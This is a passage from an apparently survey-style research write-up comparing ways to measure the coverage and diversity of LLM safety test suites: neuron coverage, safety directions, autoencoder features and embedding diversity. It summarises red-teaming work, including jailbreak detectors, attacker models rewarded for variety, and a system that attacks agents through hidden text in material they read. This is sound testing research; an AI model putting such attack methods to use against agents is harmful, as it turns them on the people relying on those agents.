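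The combined gain is large enough to matter, but coverage may not explain all of it. Texts that raised coverage went back into the queue for further changes, so the guided inputs could be further from the originals than the random ones. A control that returned randomly chosen texts to the queue would show how much of the gain came from coverage.

### Neurons, directions and features as units

| | Neurons | Safety directions in RACC | Autoencoder features |
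|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None beyond setting a threshold | About 100 harmful prompts | Training on millions or billions of activation vectors |
| Units per layer | Every neuron | 64 | About 65,000 for Qwen3-8B |
| Possible pairs per layer | Usually too many to cover | 2,016 | About 2.1 billion |
| What explains a gap | Nothing readily available | The calibration prompts that score highest on the direction | A written description |

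Neurons have an advantage over the other units because everyone who tests the same model starts from the same list, as with lines of code. But a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, so a tester who finds an inactive one has little idea what prompt would activate it.

Safety directions take little compute to find, and there are few enough that a tester can count combinations of them. Pairwise coverage could in principle expose a gap like the untested clown in the neuron-coverage example. The analysis also gives the same directions every time for the same calibration set, while the result of training an autoencoder depends on the seed. However, the directions must be perpendicular to one another, and there is no reason to expect real categories of harm to be. One direction may therefore mix several harms, as a neuron does.

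RACC's main limitation is that everything in it comes from the calibration set. Each of the 32 clusters contains at least one calibration prompt, so running the calibration prompts as a test suite would give 100% cluster coverage. A high value means a suite is about as varied as the 100 prompts the tester already had. An autoencoder learns from general text instead, so its dictionary can contain features for subjects that no safety tester listed. Choosing only the features that a judge model considers relevant to safety loses some of this advantage.

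### New failures or known kinds?

In the controlled suites, the RACC researchers added jailbreaks they already knew worked. This shows how often a known failure raises coverage, but a tester needs to know how often a prompt that raises coverage reveals an unknown failure.

A prompt that raises coverage may be unlikely to expose a failure, even if most failures raise coverage. Suppose 1% of the prompts in a pool would expose a new failure. If 60% of those prompts and 20% of the others raise coverage, then a prompt that raises coverage has a 2.9% chance of exposing a failure. Selecting by coverage would nearly triple the tester's success rate. But if failures and ordinary new prompts raise coverage about equally often, as errors and noise nearly did for Ren and colleagues, the chance stays at about 1%.

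One of RACC's experiments suggests that its measure gives higher scores to test suites that cover the kinds of harm it was calibrated on. The researchers divided ORBench's ten categories of harm into five pairs and calibrated on one pair at a time. Coverage was 10% lower for a suite that shared only one category with the calibration set than for a suite that shared both, and 25% lower for a suite that shared neither. RACC presents this as evidence that the measure tracks the intended concepts, which is reasonable if the tester has a complete list of harms. It is a drawback for someone looking for unlisted harms, because a suite that explores them would score lower than one that keeps to the listed ones.

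Classifiers that read a model's internal activity can have a similar weakness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts using a model's activation vectors. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but they recognised at most 31%, and in one case none, of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a collection they had not seen. They had learned typical phrasing and alarming words more than harmfulness. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of prompts with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, the classifiers still labelled 63% to 92% of the prompts as harmful.

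RACC may not share this fault, because it does not train a classifier. But it cites Wang and colleagues' study as part of its evidence that models represent safety concepts internally, and then states that such representations generalise to unseen prompts. The classifiers in that study largely failed to do so.

Zhou and colleagues had better results with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They trained a classifier on one collection of jailbreaks, using only the number of active neurons in each part of the model, and it recognised 77% to 100% of the jailbreaks from three other sources. But jailbreaks from any source tend to look unlike everyday questions, so the classifier could have succeeded by recognising unusual prompts.

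Researchers could test whether RACC helps with new kinds of failure by leaving some categories out of the calibration set and repeating the ranking of attempted jailbreaks. If they left out ten of SorryBench's 44 categories and the ranking still placed successful attempts from those ten earlier than a random order would, RACC would be useful for harms the tester hadn't listed. The same test would work for autoencoder features.

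## How does feature coverage compare with the diversity of prompt embeddings?

A text-embedding model turns a text into a single vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A tester can embed every prompt in a suite and measure how spread out the vectors are. This requires neither the tested model's weights nor an autoencoder, so feature coverage is worth the extra work only if it offers something that embedding diversity does not.

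### Four measures of embedding diversity

Let $e_i$ be the vector of prompt $i$, scaled to length 1, in a suite of $n$ prompts. The cosine distance between two prompts is $1 - e_i \cdot e_j$. It is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. The simplest measure is the average over all pairs:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}(1 - e_i\cdot e_j)$$

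Geometric diversity uses a volume instead. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, adapted it to the testing of neural networks. If the rows of the matrix $V$ are the prompts' vectors, then

$$G = \det(VV^{\top})$$

which is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, it equals $\sin^2\theta$. A single pair of identical prompts makes $G$ zero, however varied the others are, so testers have to delete duplicates first. $G$ is also zero whenever a suite has more prompts than the vectors have entries.

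Friedman and Dieng introduced the Vendi score in 2023. It uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the matrix $VV^{\top}/n$, which add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that the Vendi score is 1 when all the texts are identical and $n$ when all their vectors are perpendicular, so it can serve as an effective number of different texts. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) prefers it to the average distance because it depends on how the similarities are arranged as well as on their average. For example, one suite might contain 50 copies each of two prompts whose vectors are perpendicular, while another might contain 100 prompts that are all 0.505 apart from each other. The average distance is 0.505 in both suites, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and about 20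 for the second.

*Finding the Right Balance* (2026), which uses the score to choose documents for a search system, cautions that the score counts geometrically distinct embeddings, which need not equal the number of distinct pieces of content. The score also depends on the embedding model, so *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only under the same one. Rankings may depend less on the embedding model than the scores themselves do. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, the same method of generating ideas ranked first with all five embedding models tested.

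The fourth measure is the share of clusters that the suite reaches. A tester embeds a reference corpus, sorts the vectors into $m$ clusters, and counts the clusters that contain at least one prompt from the suite. This measure is the most similar to feature coverage, because it also has a denominator and a list of what the suite missed. But one prompt can activate hundreds of features, whereas it belongs to only one cluster, so 200 prompts can reach at most 200 clusters.

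### Two suites that the measures rank differently

Suppose a tester of a general assistant has six target features: summarising, explaining to children, converting units, arithmetic, translating and finding mistakes. Suite A has three prompts on unrelated subjects:

- Summarise the history of the piano for a child.
- Summarise how bees make honey for a child.
- Summarise the rules of chess for a child.

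Suite B has three prompts about one bread recipe:

- Double this bread recipe and convert the cups to grams.
- Translate this bread recipe into French.
- Summarise this bread recipe and point out any mistakes.

An embedding model that groups texts mainly by subject might put the prompts of suite A at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in a plane, and those of suite B at 0, 10 and 20 degrees. In this example, the cluster measure divides the half circle from 0 to 180 degrees into four clusters of 45 degrees each.

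| Measure | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine distance | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Geometric diversity, all three prompts | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric diversity, first two prompts | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Clusters reached | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Target features activated | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Geometric diversity is zero for both full suites because three vectors in a plane enclose no volume. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the problem arises only with large suites.

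Which suite is more useful depends on the model's faults. If the model confuses cups with grams, only suite B can reveal it, while only suite A can reveal invented facts about bees. The coverage scores depend on which target features the tester chooses. With features for music, insects and board games, suite A would have had the higher coverage.

### Comparisons on training data

*Less is Enough* contains the only direct comparisons with autoencoder features, and they concern training data. It reports how closely several measures of a dataset's diversity tracked the score of the toxicity classifier trained on it.

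| Measure of the training data | Correlation with the classifier's score |
|---|---|
| Share of words that are distinct | −0.58 |
| Share of word pairs that are distinct | −0.33 |
| Evenness of word pairs (bigram entropy) | +0.57 |
| Variety in pairs of parts of speech | −0.66 |
| Embedding measures, including mean cosine distance | Weak and inconsistent |
| Feature coverage | +0.93 |

The paper's main text describes all the rival measures as weakly correlated with performance. This is true of the embedding measures, but another measure's correlation of −0.66 is fairly strong and in the wrong direction. The researchers suggest that varied sentence structure adds stylistic noise, but the result could also be chance. With only the eight synthetic datasets in the paper's main comparison, a correlation has to be beyond about 0.71 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual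 5% level.

The comparison also favours feature coverage because coverage counted only features that GPT-4o-mini had judged relevant to toxicity, while the embedding measures included all variation, even in harmless subjects. This filtering does not depend on autoencoders. A fairer test would also have GPT-4o-mini judge which clusters of embeddings are relevant, and would count how many of those each dataset reached.

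Another experiment came closer to this by using embeddings to set targets. The researchers sorted Llama's ordinary activation vectors into clusters and generated examples for the clusters that had too few, with the same budget as for features. This raised the classifier's score by 6.6 points to 45.57, well below the 62.60 for missing features. However, the description of the cluster method mentions no relevance filter, so the better comparison is with features chosen at random, which gave 50.61. That difference is about 5 points, only slightly more than the standard deviation of 4.4 for the missing-features score. The clusters also came from Llama's own activations, so the experiment does not show how a separate text-embedding model would have done.

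*Less is Enough* provides some evidence by comparing data generated to cover missing features with data from SynAlign, a rival method that it describes as maximising the distances between embeddings. The toxicity classifier scored 58.83 with SynAlign's data, the best result of any rival method and within a standard deviation of the 62.60 for missing features. The difference was clearer when the researchers trained only the classifier's final layer, with scores of 42.68 for SynAlign and 49.12 for missing features and standard deviations of about half a point. In instruction following, SynAlign's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 11%, compared with 21% for missing features. Embedding distance is therefore a reasonable guide to choosing training data for some tasks, though features did better on average.

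### Why the proof does not settle the matter

*Less is Enough* also contains a mathematical argument for features over clusters. It assigns each feature $i$ to the cluster $\phi(i)$ that most often contains the reference texts activating it. A tester who sees only clusters would count feature $i$ as covered if the data reached $\phi(i)$. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{merge}}$ be the share of features that this method wrongly counts as covered, and $\mathcal{E}$ the share on which it is wrong in either direction. Proposition G.1 states that

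$$\mathcal{E} \ge \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{merge}} \ge 0$$

while counting features directly involves no error.

For example, the features for theft and for insults might both belong to a cluster of hostile requests. If the data contain insults but nothing about theft, they still reach the cluster, and the tester wrongly counts theft as covered. With only these two features, both shares are one half.

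The proposition is true, but its conclusion follows from the definitions. Feature counts are exact because the proof defines coverage as the share of features activated. If it had defined coverage as the share of clusters reached, cluster counts would be exact and feature counts approximate. The inequality also allows both errors to be zero, so it does not establish that cluster counts are less accurate in practice. Because the proposition does not involve model failures, it cannot show whether a test suite chosen by features would find more of them than one chosen by clusters.

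### Do the measurements have to come from the tested model?

Bohacek and colleagues decided against using a separate text-embedding model because the gaps it revealed would not reflect anything the tested model represents, and because its dimensions would be harder to interpret than sparse-autoencoder features.

Their own results weaken the first reason. Gemma's dictionary revealed similar themes in Llama's performance, so they concluded that testers can evaluate a model without its own dictionary. If Gemma's dictionary can replace Llama's, an embedding model might be able to as well. *Less is Enough* also found that another model's dictionary can work better than a model's own. Training data based on features from Llama's dictionary improved Qwen2's toxicity detection by 1.6 to 5.1 points more than data based on Qwen2's own features, and Llama improved most with data based on Mistral's.

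Prompt embeddings may reveal some gaps that feature coverage cannot, because a dictionary has no features for concepts the model does not represent. Suppose a model does not distinguish two drugs with similar names. Its activations may be nearly identical for both, so its dictionary would have no separate features for them, and a question about either would count as covering both. An embedding model trained on medical text could place the two questions far apart and lead the tester to ask both.

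The second reason is stronger, though it applies more to some embedding measures than to others. A tester cannot work out what to write next from an average distance of 0.4 or a Vendi score. An unreached cluster is more helpful, because it contains texts from the reference corpus that a person can read or a language model can summarise. A feature description is usually more specific than a summary of a cluster, and a tester can check whether a new prompt activates the feature. But the description can be wrong, as the previous sections explained, while the texts in a cluster are at least real examples.

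### Evidence from image classifiers

The 2021 study by Aghababaeyan and colleagues predates ChatGPT and the use of sparse autoencoders on language models. It compared diversity with internal coverage in small image classifiers. The researchers obtained a vector for each picture from VGG-16, a separate network trained to recognise objects, and used the vectors to calculate the geometric diversity of sets of test pictures. They compared this with seven coverage criteria, most of which count neurons.

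They tested six combinations of model and dataset at five set sizes, for a total of 30 settings. In each setting, they drew 60 random sets of the same size and correlated each measure with the number of faults found. Geometric diversity had a positive and statistically significant correlation in all 30 settings. The best coverage criterion, which divides each neuron's activation range into intervals, had such a correlation in five settings, basic neuron coverage in two, and one criterion in none. Diversity and coverage were also mostly unrelated, with only 13 of 175 correlations between them positive and significant.

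The sets were of equal size, so size cannot explain the result. The correlations were modest, at 0.25 to 0.39 in the four combinations that used simpler networks and handwritten digits, clothing or small photographs. The result is also somewhat circular. Because many wrong answers can have the same cause, the researchers grouped similar misclassified pictures into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault, and a set with more varied pictures tends to fall into more clusters. To check for this, they counted how many clusters of all pictures, right or wrong, each set reached, and found no significant positive correlation with faults in eight settings. This weakens the objection, although it tests a count of clusters rather than geometric diversity itself.

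The same group's later method, *DeepGD* (2023), selects tests by combining geometric diversity with the model's uncertainty about its answers. These results are a good reason to include embedding diversity in any test of feature coverage. They do not show that it would outperform feature coverage, since none of the criteria that diversity outperformed counted autoencoder features.

### Selecting tests for language models

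Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, tested language models by selecting diverse inputs. They ran 46 tasks, each with a fixed instruction and a pool of inputs, on GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, whose weights are not public. Their method is a version of adaptive random testing. It samples candidates from the pool, measures the distance from each candidate to the nearest test already chosen, and runs the candidate with the greatest distance.

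The study compared cosine distance between sentence embeddings with two simpler distances. One is based on two-character or two-word sequences. The other, normalised compression distance, treats two texts as similar if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. The study measured how early the failures appeared in the test order, on a scale from 0 to 100 where random order scores about 50.

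Across the 46 tasks, compression distance was significantly better than random order, but sentence embeddings were not. These overall results hide a difference between the two collections of tasks. The table shows averages of the published results for individual tasks.

| Tasks | Sentence embeddings, compared with random order | Compression distance, compared with random order |
|---|---|---|
| 26 from BIG-Bench Hard (mostly puzzles) | −1.4 points | +4.7 points |
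| 20 from Public Pool of Prompts (mostly questions about ordinary text) | +2.4 points | +2.2 points |

Sentence embeddings scored 66.6 on a task of sorting short encyclopedia texts into categories, compared with 50.1 for random order. They scored 26.1 on a task of counting objects in a list, far worse than chance. Yoon and colleagues note that some inputs, such as strings of brackets, are hard to represent by meaning. Most red-teaming prompts are in ordinary language, where embeddings did as well as compression, but requests disguised in code or scrambled spelling are more like the counting and bracket puzzles.

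Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that compression distance failed on image classifiers. It hardly changed as sets of images became more varied, and scoring a set of 100 took about an hour. A diversity measure that works for one kind of input can therefore be useless for another.

Yoon and colleagues also found that their diversity method revealed failures slightly earlier, with every distance metric they tried, when it measured distance only from tests that the model had passed. The method could then return to the neighbourhood of a failure, which is helpful to a developer who wants several examples of one mistake. Someone looking for new kinds of failure would instead measure distance from earlier failures. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) scores the novelty of a failing input by its embedding distance from the nearest failure already found.

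### Diversity in red-teaming

Researchers who train language models to write attacks often reward variety, because the model otherwise tends to repeat attacks that have worked. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites several such methods and argues for tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate.

Much of this work measures variety in words. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which has a model write attacks from the viewpoint of different characters, bases its main diversity score on how many words the prompts share. It uses this score for consistency with earlier studies and adds embedding distances as a supplement. Other methods reward an attack for having a low cosine similarity to previous ones. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) objects that this does not necessarily produce different styles of attack or categories of risk. An attacker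 could earn the reward by using the same role-play trick to ask about forged passports, poisons and stolen cars. The paper's method instead rewards the attacker for covering a chosen set of styles and risks.

*ASPIRE* (2026), a system for attacking AI agents through text hidden in the material they read, measures the diversity of its successful attacks. It sorts confirmed vulnerabilities by consequence, attack method and where the text was hidden. One of its scores is the probability that two vulnerabilities drawn at random belong to different categories. Ten vulnerabilities that all lead to stolen funds would score 0 for consequence, and ten spread evenly over five consequences would score 0.8. These scores are closer to what a tester wants to know than prompt diversity is, but they can be computed only after the tests have run, and someone has to define the categories.

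None of these studies measured autoencoder features, so they cannot show whether features would have led to more varied failures than embeddings did.

### Cost, access and ease of gaming

| | Embedding diversity | Feature coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Choose a published embedding model | Find or train a dictionary, then describe and select features |
| Cost of measuring a suite | One pass through a small model, then comparisons between prompts | One pass through a language model, plus the autoencoder |
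| Access to the tested model | None | Its weights, unless another model's dictionary stands in |
| Comparing the tests of several models | One scale for all of them | A separate dictionary for each, or one shared reader model |
| What a gap looks like | Nothing specific for distances, or a group of reference texts for clusters | A written description, with passages that activate the feature |
| Easiest way to raise the score | Add prompts that are off-topic or garbled | Add long prompts or lists of words |

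The clearest difference is how much access to the tested model each method needs. Yoon and colleagues could choose tests for GPT-4o because they needed only the inputs and, for one version of the method, the answers. A tester could also compute feature coverage for a GPT-4o suite using an open model and its dictionary, but would have to assume that the open model's features are a good guide to GPT-4o's failures.

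Most of the work in feature coverage comes before any test suite is measured. *Less is Enough* trained its autoencoder with three passes over about 113 million tokens, then used GPT-4o-mini to describe the features. After that, measuring a suite adds almost no computation for anyone who would run the prompts on an open model anyway. Bohacek and colleagues estimate that the autoencoder adds about one matrix multiplication at a single layer, which is a small part of running the model.

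Embedding measures are quick to compute for small suites. In *Finding the Right Balance*, a Vendi score for five documents took about 20 microseconds once the embeddings were in memory. Computing time rises with the number of pairs, which is almost 200 million for 20,000 prompts. The tester can avoid comparing every pair by using the matrix $V^{\top}V/n$, which gives the same Vendi score and whose size depends only on the length of the vectors. Choosing a varied subset takes longer. With a pool of 1,000 inputs, Yoon and colleagues needed 44 seconds for sentence embeddings, and 1,648 seconds to select half the pool with a method that compares whole sets by compression. Having people judge the replies takes much longer than either.

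Both measures are easy to inflate. If a tester adds a line of random letters to suite B and the embedding model places it at 100 degrees, the mean distance rises from 0.03 to 0.52, although the new prompt tests nothing of interest. Feature coverage might not change. The tester could also add the words "convert, double, translate, correct" to the end of one prompt in suite A. With maximum pooling and a threshold of zero, this could activate the four missing features and raise coverage to 100%, while the embedding would move only a little. Reporting both measures makes either kind of inflation easier to notice.

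### Combining the two

The simplest way to combine the two is to use features to choose what to test and embeddings to vary the prompts. For each target feature, a tester could generate 20 prompts that activate it and keep the five whose embeddings are farthest apart, instead of using a single prompt.

A tester choosing from a fixed pool could instead give each candidate $x$ a score that includes both:

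$$s(x) = \frac{|F(x)\setminus F(D)|}{|F|} + \alpha \min_{y\in D}\,(1 - e_x\cdot e_y)$$

The first term is the share of target features that $x$ would newly cover, where $F(x)$ and $F(D)$ contain only target features. The second is the distance from $x$ to the nearest prompt already in the suite $D$, weighted by the constant $\alpha$. For suite B, a request to explain magnets to a child would score well on both terms. Once every target feature is covered, the first term is zero for all candidates and the choice depends on distance alone. Nobody has yet tested such a score on harmful behaviour, and $\alpha$ would have to be set by experiment.

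Embeddings can also be used to group similar features. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, had a language model describe 36,864 features of the small model SmolLM2. They embedded the descriptions and arranged them in a map with several levels of detail. One region contains many features for arrows, bullets and other menu and list symbols, with almost interchangeable descriptions. Marcílio-Jr and Eler built the map for exploring features and did not use it to measure coverage, but a tester could count the regions of such a map instead of individual features. Two features can have similar descriptions and still be active on different texts, so the tester could check whether the features in a region tend to be active on the same prompts.
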